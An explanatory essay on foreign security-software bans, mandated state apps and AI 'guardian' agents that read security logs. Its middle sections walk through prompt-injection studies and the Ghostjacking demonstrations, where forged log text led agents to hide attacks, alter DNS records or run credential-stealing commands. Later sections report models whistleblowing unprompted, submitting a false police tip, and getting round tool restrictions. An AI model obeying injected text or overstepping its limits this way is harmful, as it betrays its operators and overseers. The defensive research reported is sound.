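*Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (Reuters, January 2026) cited three unnamed sources who said China had told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. The authorities worried that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Bloomberg then saw the directive. Lee's *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* reported that companies had to find any such products and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026.

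The directive accused the vendors of having ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence. In a notice dated December 19, 2025, a securities regulator also claimed that Palo Alto Networks' products had "security issues", without saying what they were. Commerce had at least published its reasoning about Kaspersky and let the company respond.

The reports name sixteen companies, including CrowdStrike, Check Point, Fortinet and McAfee. At least four of them told reporters that they didn't sell in China, which suggests that officials started from a list of prominent vendors rather than from problems they had found in particular products. Microsoft isn't among the sixteen, although Defender has the same kind of access and comes with every copy of Windows. Chinese companies would find it much harder to replace Windows than to change their antivirus, so officials may have considered the difficulty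 of replacement as well as the risk.

On August 6, 2026, China's internet regulator announced a national security review of the products that Palo Alto Networks sells in China, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The deadline for replacing those products had already passed, so some organisations had probably not complied.

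Russia had already ordered government bodies, state corporations and operators of critical infrastructure, in a decree of May 2022, to stop using security tools from "unfriendly" states by January 1, 2025, according to the law firm ALRUD (2024). TASS's *Putin bans use of cybersecurity services from unfriendly countries since 2025* reports that Vladimir Putin extended the ban to security services on June 13, 2024, a week before the US Commerce Department announced its ban on Kaspersky.

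Foreign products' share of Russia's endpoint security market fell from 26% in 2021 to 4.6% in 2025, according to *В России успешно импортозаместили антивирусное ПО* (2026), an article on the Russian news site APN. The decree contributed to the fall, but several Western vendors also stopped selling in Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

All three governments may be right about the risk. Reuters reports that security companies often employ former intelligence officers and work closely with their countries' defence establishments. The Anchorage Daily News reports that the NSA barred its own analysts from using Kaspersky's antivirus at work, largely because the NSA had itself exploited antivirus software to hack foreign targets.

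A country that replaces foreign security software with its own protects itself against foreign governments but leaves its citizens more exposed to their own government. For a Russian journalist or a Chinese lawyer, the local product may well be more dangerous. Many smaller countries have no large security vendor, so they can only choose which foreign government to trust.

### Apps that governments require

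In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered computer makers to supply a filtering program called Green Dam with every PC sold in the country from July 1. The ministry presented it as a way to protect children from pornography. Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan examined the program that June. They found that it checked images for large areas of skin colour and also compared the text on the screen with lists of banned phrases, some of them political or connected with the Falun Gong religious movement. If it found a match, it could close the program the person was using.

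Green Dam also made computers easier to attack. It didn't check the length of web addresses, so a website could use an overlong one to overflow the program's memory and take control of a visitor's computer. A similar mistake in how it read its filter lists let its makers, or someone impersonating them, run code on users' machines through an update. The researchers found both flaws in less than a day of testing.

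If the order had taken effect as planned, the same flaws would soon have been on tens of millions of new computers. The ministry postponed the order on June 30, after protests from users and computer makers, and said in August that private buyers would not be required to have the program. Schools and internet cafés still used it.

Jingwang Weishi (roughly "clean internet guardian") was more intrusive. In July 2017 authorities in part of Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, told residents to install it on their Android phones, and police stopped people to check. The official notice said the app would find terrorist and illegal religious videos, images and documents. Most of the people under the heaviest surveillance in Xinjiang are Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority.

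Researchers working with the US government-funded Open Technology Fund analysed the app in 2018. The app compared a hash of each file it examined on the phone with a list of hashes of forbidden files. If it found a match, it told the user to delete the file. It also sent details of the file, the phone's number and its hardware identifier to a server without encryption, so others on the same network could read them.

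A list of hashes doesn't reveal what the forbidden files contain. A resident could not look up whether a particular sermon or song was on it, and the authorities could add new files at any time. The app worked much like a simple virus scanner, but for the people who had to install it, it was an unending search of their phones.

India's Sanchar Saathi is a much milder case. People can use the app to block a stolen phone, report suspected fraud, and check which mobile numbers are registered in their name. On November 28, 2025, the telecommunications department gave phone makers 90 days to install it on all new phones and told them to add it to unsold phones through a software update. The app had to be visible when the owner first set up the phone, and makers had to ensure that nobody disabled or restricted its functions.

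Privacy groups and opposition politicians objected, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. The minister responsible then said that users could delete the app, which seemed to conflict with the order's wording. The government withdrew the order on December 3, saying that compulsion was unnecessary because so many people were now installing the app voluntarily.

Critics of Sanchar Saathi were more worried about what it could become than about what it already did, since an update can add new functions to an app that is on every phone and that nobody can remove. No analysis had shown that it spied on people. Their objection was the argument from capability again, made this time by citizens against their own government. It succeeded within a week because phone makers could refuse the order and newspapers could print it, options that nobody in Ürümqi had.

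### What separates one vendor from another

An argument for banning one vendor's security software has to depend on how that vendor differs from others. Every endpoint agent can read files and install updates, and every vendor is subject to some government. If these two facts were enough to justify a ban, every country should ban all security software.

One difference between the United States and Russia is the law. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. American law can evidently be used to demand altered software, but a company can contest the demand before an independent judge. A Russian company that defied the FSB would be much less likely to succeed.

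Democracies also issue secret orders. In early 2025 newspapers revealed that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. British law barred Apple from confirming the order, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from customers in the UK. Courts may also protect a vendor's customers unequally. The US Constitution's limits on searches generally don't cover foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company has little reason to rely on them.

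Ownership and location matter too, but a company's registered address can mislead. Crypto AG was Swiss, and Switzerland's neutrality made its machines more attractive to the governments the CIA wanted to spy on. It is more useful to ask who can sign an update and which country those people and their families live in.

Technical limits may be the most reliable difference, because they hold whatever a government orders. If an agent accepts only updates that every customer receives, a state can't quietly send one customer a special version. If the agent can't upload documents at all, the vendor has none to hand over. But someone other than the vendor has to enforce these limits, or the vendor could remove them with its next update. On most computers this would be the maker of the operating system, and many governments outside the United States would be reluctant to rely on Microsoft for this.

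The risk also depends on the customer. Russian intelligence has little use for most people's personal files but would value those of a company that makes missile parts. A ban limited to government and defence work would have been easier to justify than one that covered everybody. The strongest argument for the wider ban is probably the case of the NSA worker who took secret files home, because a ban on government systems would not have covered the worker's home computer.

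### An AI guardian under several governments

An antivirus program usually comes from one vendor, but an AI guardian agent may depend on several companies in different countries. For example, a German engineering firm might buy a guardian from an Israeli operator. The operator might use an American company's language model, which runs in an Irish data centre owned by another American company. Commerce's three questions about jurisdiction, data and updates would then have a different answer for each company.

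Israel could order the operator to change the guardian's system prompt. The United States could order the cloud host to copy the data passing through its servers, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, covers data that American companies control abroad. Irish authorities could also demand data. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

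Governments would also find a guardian more useful than an antivirus program. To search for secrets with antivirus software, someone has to write a rule containing a code name or other pattern they already know. A guardian that reads a company's e-mail could follow an instruction to report anything about the price the company would accept for its turbine business, even if no e-mail used those words. The instruction might be a single sentence in one customer's prompt, where no outside researcher would see it.

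The US Commerce Department worried that Kaspersky might withhold detection rules from chosen customers. An operator could similarly tell a guardian not to warn one employee about messages from one sender, and to protect everyone else in the company as usual.

Cutting off the service would also do more damage with a guardian agent than with antivirus software. An antivirus program that stops receiving updates still recognises older malware. If the United States barred the model's developer or the cloud host from serving the German firm, the guardian would stop working at once unless the operator had another model ready.

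The firm could avoid much of this by running the guardian on its own computers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer's government then couldn't read the firm's data through the developer or switch the model off, even if the developer were in a country the firm distrusts. The firm would still have to worry about loyalties hidden in the model during training, and it would have to maintain the system itself, which many small companies couldn't do well.

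A firm that needs a hosted guardian could require two companies in different countries to sign every change to the model or prompt. A government then couldn't change the guardian's behaviour by compelling only one of the companies. Urgent fixes would take longer, and either company could block them. The signatures wouldn't keep the firm's data private, because a government could still order any company that handles the data in readable form to hand over a copy.

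## How text written by an attacker can steer an AI guardian

An outsider may be able to steer an AI guardian by writing a few sentences where the guardian will read them, which is called prompt injection. The result may be similar to changing the guardian's instructions, which a government would have to do through one of the companies behind it. Security work makes prompt injection unusually easy because security systems keep exact records of what attackers send, and an AI then reads those records as evidence.

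### How a blocked request reaches the AI

Suppose an attacker tries to break into an online shop's customer database by sending a malicious request to its website. Every web request has a user agent field, which normally holds the browser's name and version, but the sender can write anything there. The attacker fills it with a note that seems to come from the shop's head of security and describes the request as an approved test.

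The shop's firewall detects and blocks the attack. It also copies the whole request, including the note, word for word into a log, because staff may later need to know exactly what the attacker tried. The next morning an analyst asks the shop's AI guardian whether anything serious happened overnight. The guardian's software puts the night's log entries into the language model's input, together with the operator's instructions and the analyst's question. The model may treat the note as accurate and report that nothing serious happened.

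Blocking the request protected the database, but the attacker wrote the note for whoever read the log. Blocking may even help the attacker, because analysts are more likely to ask about blocked requests than about ordinary ones.

The guardian has to read hostile text, just as a virus scanner has to open hostile files. Attackers choose the web addresses they request, the usernames they try at a login page and the text they type into forms, and these are often the main evidence of an attack. If the shop removed everything an outsider could have written from the guardian's input, the guardian could still detect that a request had arrived at 2:14 a.m., but it couldn't identify the request as an attempt to steal customer records. A guardian that protects someone from fraud likewise has to read the fraudster's messages.

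Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs are also a more reliable route to an AI than web pages. An attacker can expect a company to record an attack on its website, whereas an AI may never visit a web page that contains hidden instructions. A single request to the company's website can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

### Hiding attacks from an AI analyst

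Pandey and Bhujang tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or run commands on a server, and added injected text to one field of each malicious log. The model had no tools, so an attacker could at most make it give a wrong answer.

They compared four types of injected text:

- A direct override told the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
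- A persona attack claimed to come from someone with authority, such as a security administrator.
- Context manipulation imitated the marker at the end of a log and added a forged verdict after it.
- An obfuscated instruction was made to look like encoded data.

The model labelled logs, recommended responses and wrote summaries. For labelling, an attack succeeded if the model marked a malicious log as benign. For recommendations, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating. For summaries, it succeeded if the summary followed instructions in the injected text, left out the malicious activity or wrongly described it as harmless.

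Pandey and Bhujang also tried three defences, along with a "naive" prompt that had no defence and gave the model a role and the raw logs. The "structured" prompt put tags around each field and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. The "sanitised" version added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The "constrained" version used the structured prompt without the filter and forced the output into fixed labels or sentences.

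This made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs. The table gives the share of malicious logs on which the two most effective attacks succeeded, and the average for all four.

| Attack and task | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Persona, summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Persona, recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
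| Context, labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Context, summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Context, recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all attacks and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, but they spoiled up to 15% of summaries. Obfuscated instructions never worked. Persona attacks hid 68% of malicious logs under the naive prompt and 15% under the structured prompt. When the model had to choose from fixed labels, these attacks still hid 33%, probably because the false claim of authority had influenced the model's judgement before it chose a label.

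Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With context manipulation and the naive prompt, 96% of summaries failed, either by leaving out the attack or by making it sound minor. None of them explicitly called the log benign, so a company that checked its guardian only for wrong labels would have missed all of these failures.

The best average attack success rate, 11.8%, overstates the defence's strength because half of the attack types hardly ever worked, and an attacker could avoid them. For persona attacks and context manipulation alone, the average across the three tasks fell from 50.5% under the naive prompt to 23.5% under the constrained one.

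Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple simulator, based on earlier research, to predict how a model would respond. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious logs under the naive prompt, but the real figure was zero. Model developers had apparently trained their models to resist this attack, the best-known one. Results from GPT-4o mini could become outdated in the same way, so the 68% is weak evidence of how often a persona attack would fool a current model.

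### More logs, more models

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, LogInject, in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Of its 12,847 log entries, 2,569 (one in five) carry injected text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, cause false alarms, extract information, or take over the model's output. Without special defences, they succeeded up to 88.2% of the time, and 83.4% on average across three production models.

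This average is about three times the 26.6% that Pandey and Bhujang found under their naive prompt, but the two figures measure different things. LogInject counts attacks with four aims, including leaks and false alarms. Pandey and Bhujang counted only attempts to hide or play down an attack, and their average includes a type of injection that never worked.

Karanjai and colleagues also split injected instructions across several log entries, so that each would look harmless to a filter checking one entry at a time. The model read the entries together, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks reduced successful attacks by about 90%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. Karanjai and colleagues conclude that an AI reading logs is inherently a confused deputy, because it uses the defender's authority while reading the attacker's words.

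The success rate also depends heavily on the setting. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five open models summarised security logs under nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%).

### Ghostjacking: when the AI can act

A false summary can delay the response to an attack, but a guardian that can change settings or run commands may carry out the attack itself. The Israeli startup Tenet demonstrated this kind of attack, called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026.

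The main demonstration used Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet sent a request that Cloudflare's firewall was sure to block, with a user agent field that looked like a security scanner's report of a faulty setting. The firewall logged the request. When a user asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent "fixed" the setting by changing the customer's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find the customer's computers. This could send visitors and e-mail to the attacker's server. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent reported the problem as resolved.

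Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which SC Media reports was running the model Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%.

Two other demonstrations used Datadog and Sentry, services that collect error reports from software. Websites often expose the keys used to send these reports, and Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Tenet used a Datadog key to plant a false urgent alert, and Claude Code responded by running a command that stole passwords for cloud services.

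In the Sentry attack, Sentry's AI, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's "fix" as its own finding. A coding agent trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. The same could happen with a guardian, whose warnings other agents would have good reason to trust. An attacker who couldn't get those agents to follow an instruction directly might get the guardian to pass it on.

Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to count companies that use the affected services, not companies exposed to the attack. Cloudflare and Datadog each have nearly half of the Fortune 500 as customers, but the attack also requires an AI agent that can read the logs and act on them. SC Media reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible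 Cloudflare setup, including six that were confirmed to be Fortune 500 companies.

### The same model at 90% and at 0%

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a very similar danger and got the opposite result for the same model. Shah gave eight models cloud logs that contained malicious commands and asked them to fix the problems they found. Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the commands in 160 trials. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ran 86.2% of them. When Shah told the models not to carry out any fixes, most never ran a command, but Llama still ran one in 30% of trials.

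Tenet's attack probably did better against Sonnet 4.6 than Shah's because Tenet adapted its wording to the target, while Shah used a fixed set of 32 attacks. Tenet had one AI session attack another, and each refusal revealed what wording the target might accept. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who can practise on it. The two tests also counted different things, since Shah looked for exact execution of a planted command and Tenet's Cloudflare attack needed a change of settings.

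*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks and measures how often injected text leads them to choose an unsafe action. Better prompts and checks by a language model made unsafe choices less frequent but did not stop them. In one of those checks, the model judged the proposed action without seeing the attacker's text.

### Forensic tools that hide or help the intruder

Investigators also use AI agents to examine hacked computers, where the intruder has had time to prepare the evidence. In the Black Hat Asia talk *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) connected an AI agent to Velociraptor, a tool that lets investigators collect data from many computers and run commands on them with high privileges.

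Nakajima played an intruder who had already taken over one Windows computer. The intruder created a scheduled task, which tells Windows to run a program at a set time, and wrote the injected text into the task's settings. The text began with punctuation that imitated the end of Velociraptor's data, so the rest looked like a separate message from an administrator.

In one demonstration, the agent reported finding no threat. In another, it flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and invented reasons for doing so. In the most serious ones, it used Velociraptor's privileges to run the intruder's program and to reach a Linux computer on the same network. The intruder had not broken into that computer, but Velociraptor could already run commands there.

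Nakajima measured only how often the agent hid the threat, using four prompts and 50 trials for each combination of model and prompt.

| Prompt | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

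The strict format required the agent to fill in fixed fields, such as whether a task was suspicious and why. Nakajima concludes that this reduced the success rate to about 0% for all models, although the rate for gpt-oss-120B was still 12%. But the injected text contained a request for one particular sentence, which didn't fit those fields. An attacker who knew the format could write text to suit it. The prompt's sample answer also marked a task as suspicious, which may have encouraged the models to do the same. Fixed labels were much less effective in Pandey and Bhujang's test, where the forged notes contained a request for one of the permitted labels.

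### What attackers have done so far

The studies of logs took place in laboratories, mostly with artificial data. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled tests. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. Its demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but not that they are common.

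Real attackers have tried something similar. Nakajima cites a malware sample, which Check Point described in 2025, containing text that instructed any AI analysing it to report no malware. Check Point said the text did not fool the models it tested, and the sample looked like an unfinished prototype. The text was a direct override, a type of attack that also failed when Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini to label logs.

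The lack of known victims is hard to interpret. If an injection leads a guardian to conclude that nothing happened, people may not investigate further. But the log still contains the injected text, so companies can search old records for it, and widespread use of this method would probably leave many examples.

### Ten attempts

An attacker can send another request at almost no cost. If each attempt has an 11.8% chance of success, as under Pandey and Bhujang's best defence, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is

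1 − (1 − 0.118)^10 = 1 − 0.882^10 ≈ 0.715,

or 71.5%. With the 23.5% average for the two most effective attacks, the result would be about 93%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model rejects a forged note, it will probably reject an exact copy too, so ten copies may be little better than one. Suppose 11.8% of guardians always fell for a certain note and the rest never did. The chance of fooling a randomly chosen guardian would then be 11.8%, however many times the attacker sent the note.

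VentureBeat reports results for an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success almost certain. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

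Attackers can also improve an attack over repeated attempts, as Tenet did. They usually can't see how a company's guardian responds to a log entry, so they learn little from attacking it directly. But if they know which product the company uses, they may be able to buy it, practise on their own copy, and send the target only the attack that worked.

### Why a patch cannot remove it

A programmer can fix a parsing flaw by adding the missing check, and once a machine has the update, the malicious file will fail every time. The parser may contain other mistakes, as Defender's record suggests, but each is in a specific place in the code.

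A closer comparison is SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites a December 2025 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)".

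The problem may be worse for a language model because it does not separate instructions from data. The operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the attacker's note in the log all enter the model as one stream of text. Tags can mark where the log begins and ends, but the model has to interpret the tags too, and an attacker can imitate them. The model has to understand the note to judge whether it is part of an attack, and that understanding also makes it possible for the note to steer the model.

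StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that *SoK* cites, train a model to follow instructions only in the part of its input reserved for them. This makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, whereas a correctly written database query makes it impossible for the database to treat an attacker's text as a command. A company can get a firmer guarantee by changing the system around the model so that the AI that reads hostile text has no access to the tools that act.

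### How much better current models are

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have become much more resistant since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 withstood prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the Ghostjacking tests. The same month, it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of injections hidden in material the model reads.

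Digital Applied (2026) gives more exact figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, the general release of Mythos 5. In coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and would need about 306 attempts to reach the 71.5% in the earlier example. That is a large improvement, but a program can send 306 web requests in minutes.

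Tests by outsiders can give higher figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. A selection of its results shows how much depends on the model:

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
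| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

The margins of error are about two to seven percentage points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The table also does not show that Fable 5.2 is worse than Fable 5, because PromptArmor used different tasks and attacks from Anthropic's coding test. PromptArmor also designed its attacks to work on the newest models.

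None of these figures comes from tests on security logs, so they are only a rough guide to how a guardian would perform. A persona attack relies on a false claim of authority, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That finding comes from tests of general behaviour, but it suggests that a model can improve on an injection benchmark without becoming more sceptical of people who claim to be in charge.

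Cost and privacy may also keep companies from using the most resistant models. A guardian that reads millions of log entries a day is expensive to run on a top model, so its operator may use a smaller one for most entries. Nakajima chose mainly open-weight models because investigators handle sensitive data and often work offline. Similarly, a firm that runs its guardian on its own computers to keep foreign governments out could end up with a model that ordinary criminals can deceive more easily.

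## Whose side an AI guardian takes: user, employer, vendor or state

Even a guardian that resists every injected instruction has to choose among legitimate ones. Up to five parties may expect it to take their side: the person it protects, the buyer, the vendor that runs it, the developer of its language model, and the state. When someone buys a fraud guard for their own phone, the first two are the same person. On a company laptop they are usually different and can easily want opposite things.

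### One laptop, five parties

Suppose a firm puts a guardian on an accountant's laptop to catch fraud and leaks of company data. The guardian reads whatever appears on the screen, including private webmail. In March it reads the accountant's messages to a hospital about chemotherapy. In April it notices that the accountant has approved eleven invoices from a supplier with no website, and that the payments go to the accountant's brother.

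| Party | What it wants done with the medical messages | What it wants done with the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Nobody reads or keeps them | A chance to explain before anyone else hears |
| Employer | Officially nothing, though a manager planning next year's staffing may be curious | A quick, private report, so that the firm can decide whether to call the police |
| Vendor | No lawsuit, and perhaps some examples for improving the product | A satisfied customer, which here means the employer |
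| Model developer | No scandal involving its model | No accusation that the model makes on its own initiative |
| State | Usually nothing | Evidence that nobody has deleted |

The employer makes most of these decisions because it controls the guardian's settings, but the law sets some limits. European data protection law generally forbids employers to process health data without a specific legal ground. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer had read his private messages. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him how closely it would monitor him. Employers in the United States have more freedom to monitor machines they own.

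Other parties can overrule the employer. The developer trained the model before the employer bought the guardian, the vendor can change the guardian with an update, and a government with power over any of these companies can demand what they hold. The accountant has the least influence, although the accountant's illness and job are at stake.

The invoices may also be legitimate, since the brother might run a real cleaning company that has never needed a website. Alternatively, the finance director might have ordered the accountant to approve the invoices and be sharing the money with the brother. In that case, a guardian that reports only to the finance director would warn the main culprit and expose a possible witness.

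Software can mistake private medical material for evidence of a crime. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google disabled his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

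### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank the parties

The developers of the leading models have published rules for conflicts like these. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust them in that order. Claude should treat an operator rather like a new employer, and follow reasonable instructions even if the operator gives no reasons.

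Under the constitution, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is in danger. It should not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks, or deceive users in ways that harm them. It should refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against users, including collecting their data without authorisation.

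The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. He is partly right, because Anthropic has the final say on safety. But Anthropic also asks Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people, except where Claude's own conduct could harm the company. Shany also complains that Anthropic explains little about how it uses the constitution in training, and this objection is harder to answer.

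OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to the December 18, 2025 version and lists four levels of authority: root, system, developer and user. OpenAI assigns a level to every policy and instruction, and trains its models to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules at the top, such as those against helping to make a bomb. Many lower rules are only defaults. For example, a model normally doesn't insult people, but it will if the user asks for a comic roast.

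In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI and rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance. Some further promises, including openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, cover only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so they don't apply to a guardian that another company builds on an OpenAI model.

Both companies' rules mainly protect users who talk to the model, but the accountant may never write to the guardian. In that case the firm's security staff are the users, and the accountant's messages are material for the model to examine. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests of people who are not its principals, but its specific guarantees are for users. This gap in protection seems more important for a guardian than any difference between the two companies' rankings.

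Anthropic's constitution covers only its general models, and the company has specialised ones that don't fully fit it. A security vendor that trains its own small model may have no published rules.

### Models that reported their users

Employers and employees might both worry that a guardian will decide for itself to call the police. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests in which the model sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. The testers had given it tools such as e-mail, strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, and an instruction to take initiative. In one test it sent US regulators a report that a drug company had falsified its trial data.

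O'Reilly reports that other researchers reproduced this behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, though its writer knew of no case outside research. A test called SnitchBench measures how often agents contact authorities or the media when they find evidence of great harm. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes a second test, WhistleBench, which also counts unauthorised notes that an agent saves to a file.

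In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues found that some model families blew the whistle much more often than others. Telling a model to act morally made whistleblowing substantially more likely. More complex tasks made it less likely, as did a detailed workflow and extra tools, which gave the model more obvious alternatives.

These tests resemble guardian work fairly closely, because the agent reads private records while doing another job. But their designers made the wrongdoing obvious, whereas a real guardian would see only fragments of evidence, such as eleven invoices and a surname. The workflow's effect is reassuring, because a company would normally give its guardian a workflow. A vendor could undo some of that benefit by adding a line about acting with integrity to the guardian's system prompt.

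Both developers now discourage such reports. Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company doesn't yet trust the model's judgement and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the goals its models should not adopt on their own.

A calculation supports this caution. Suppose guardians watch a million employees, of whom 1,000 commit a serious crime in a given year. If the guardians correctly flag 95% of the criminals and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, they will report 950 criminals and 9,990 innocent people, so only about 9% of the reports will be right.

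A person who looked into each case first could clear many of the innocent people. It therefore makes sense for a guardian to send its suspicions to someone the employer has named in advance, or to a second recipient, such as an outside auditor, if the case involves that person.

An employer may also ask a guardian to do something that its model will refuse. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* notes that Anthropic's models had high refusal rates in the company's own tests on a mix of tasks that included surveillance. If a manager told a guardian built on one of these models to find out which employees were planning to form a union, it might refuse.

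### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Unlike the models in the reporting tests, it had no evidence. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of the pages was a police site that collects information about murders.

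The model left the name and contact fields empty and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site's records show the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later.

Haiku 4.5 probably invented the memory because the form required an answer, and there is no evidence that it was trying to accuse anyone. No one would give a guardian this job, but a guardian may well be able to submit forms. If it filled one in using what it had read on a laptop, the false report could include a real person's name and enough true details to get past a spam filter.

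The tip was one of several episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

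Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The company was changing its training to reduce this and had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The link shorteners may be the most relevant case for guardians, though they did the least damage. Claude's operators had limited what its tool could fetch, and Claude found a way around it. If the accountant's employer blocked the guardian from private webmail, a persistent guardian investigating the invoices might look for the same messages in the browser's stored files.

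### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

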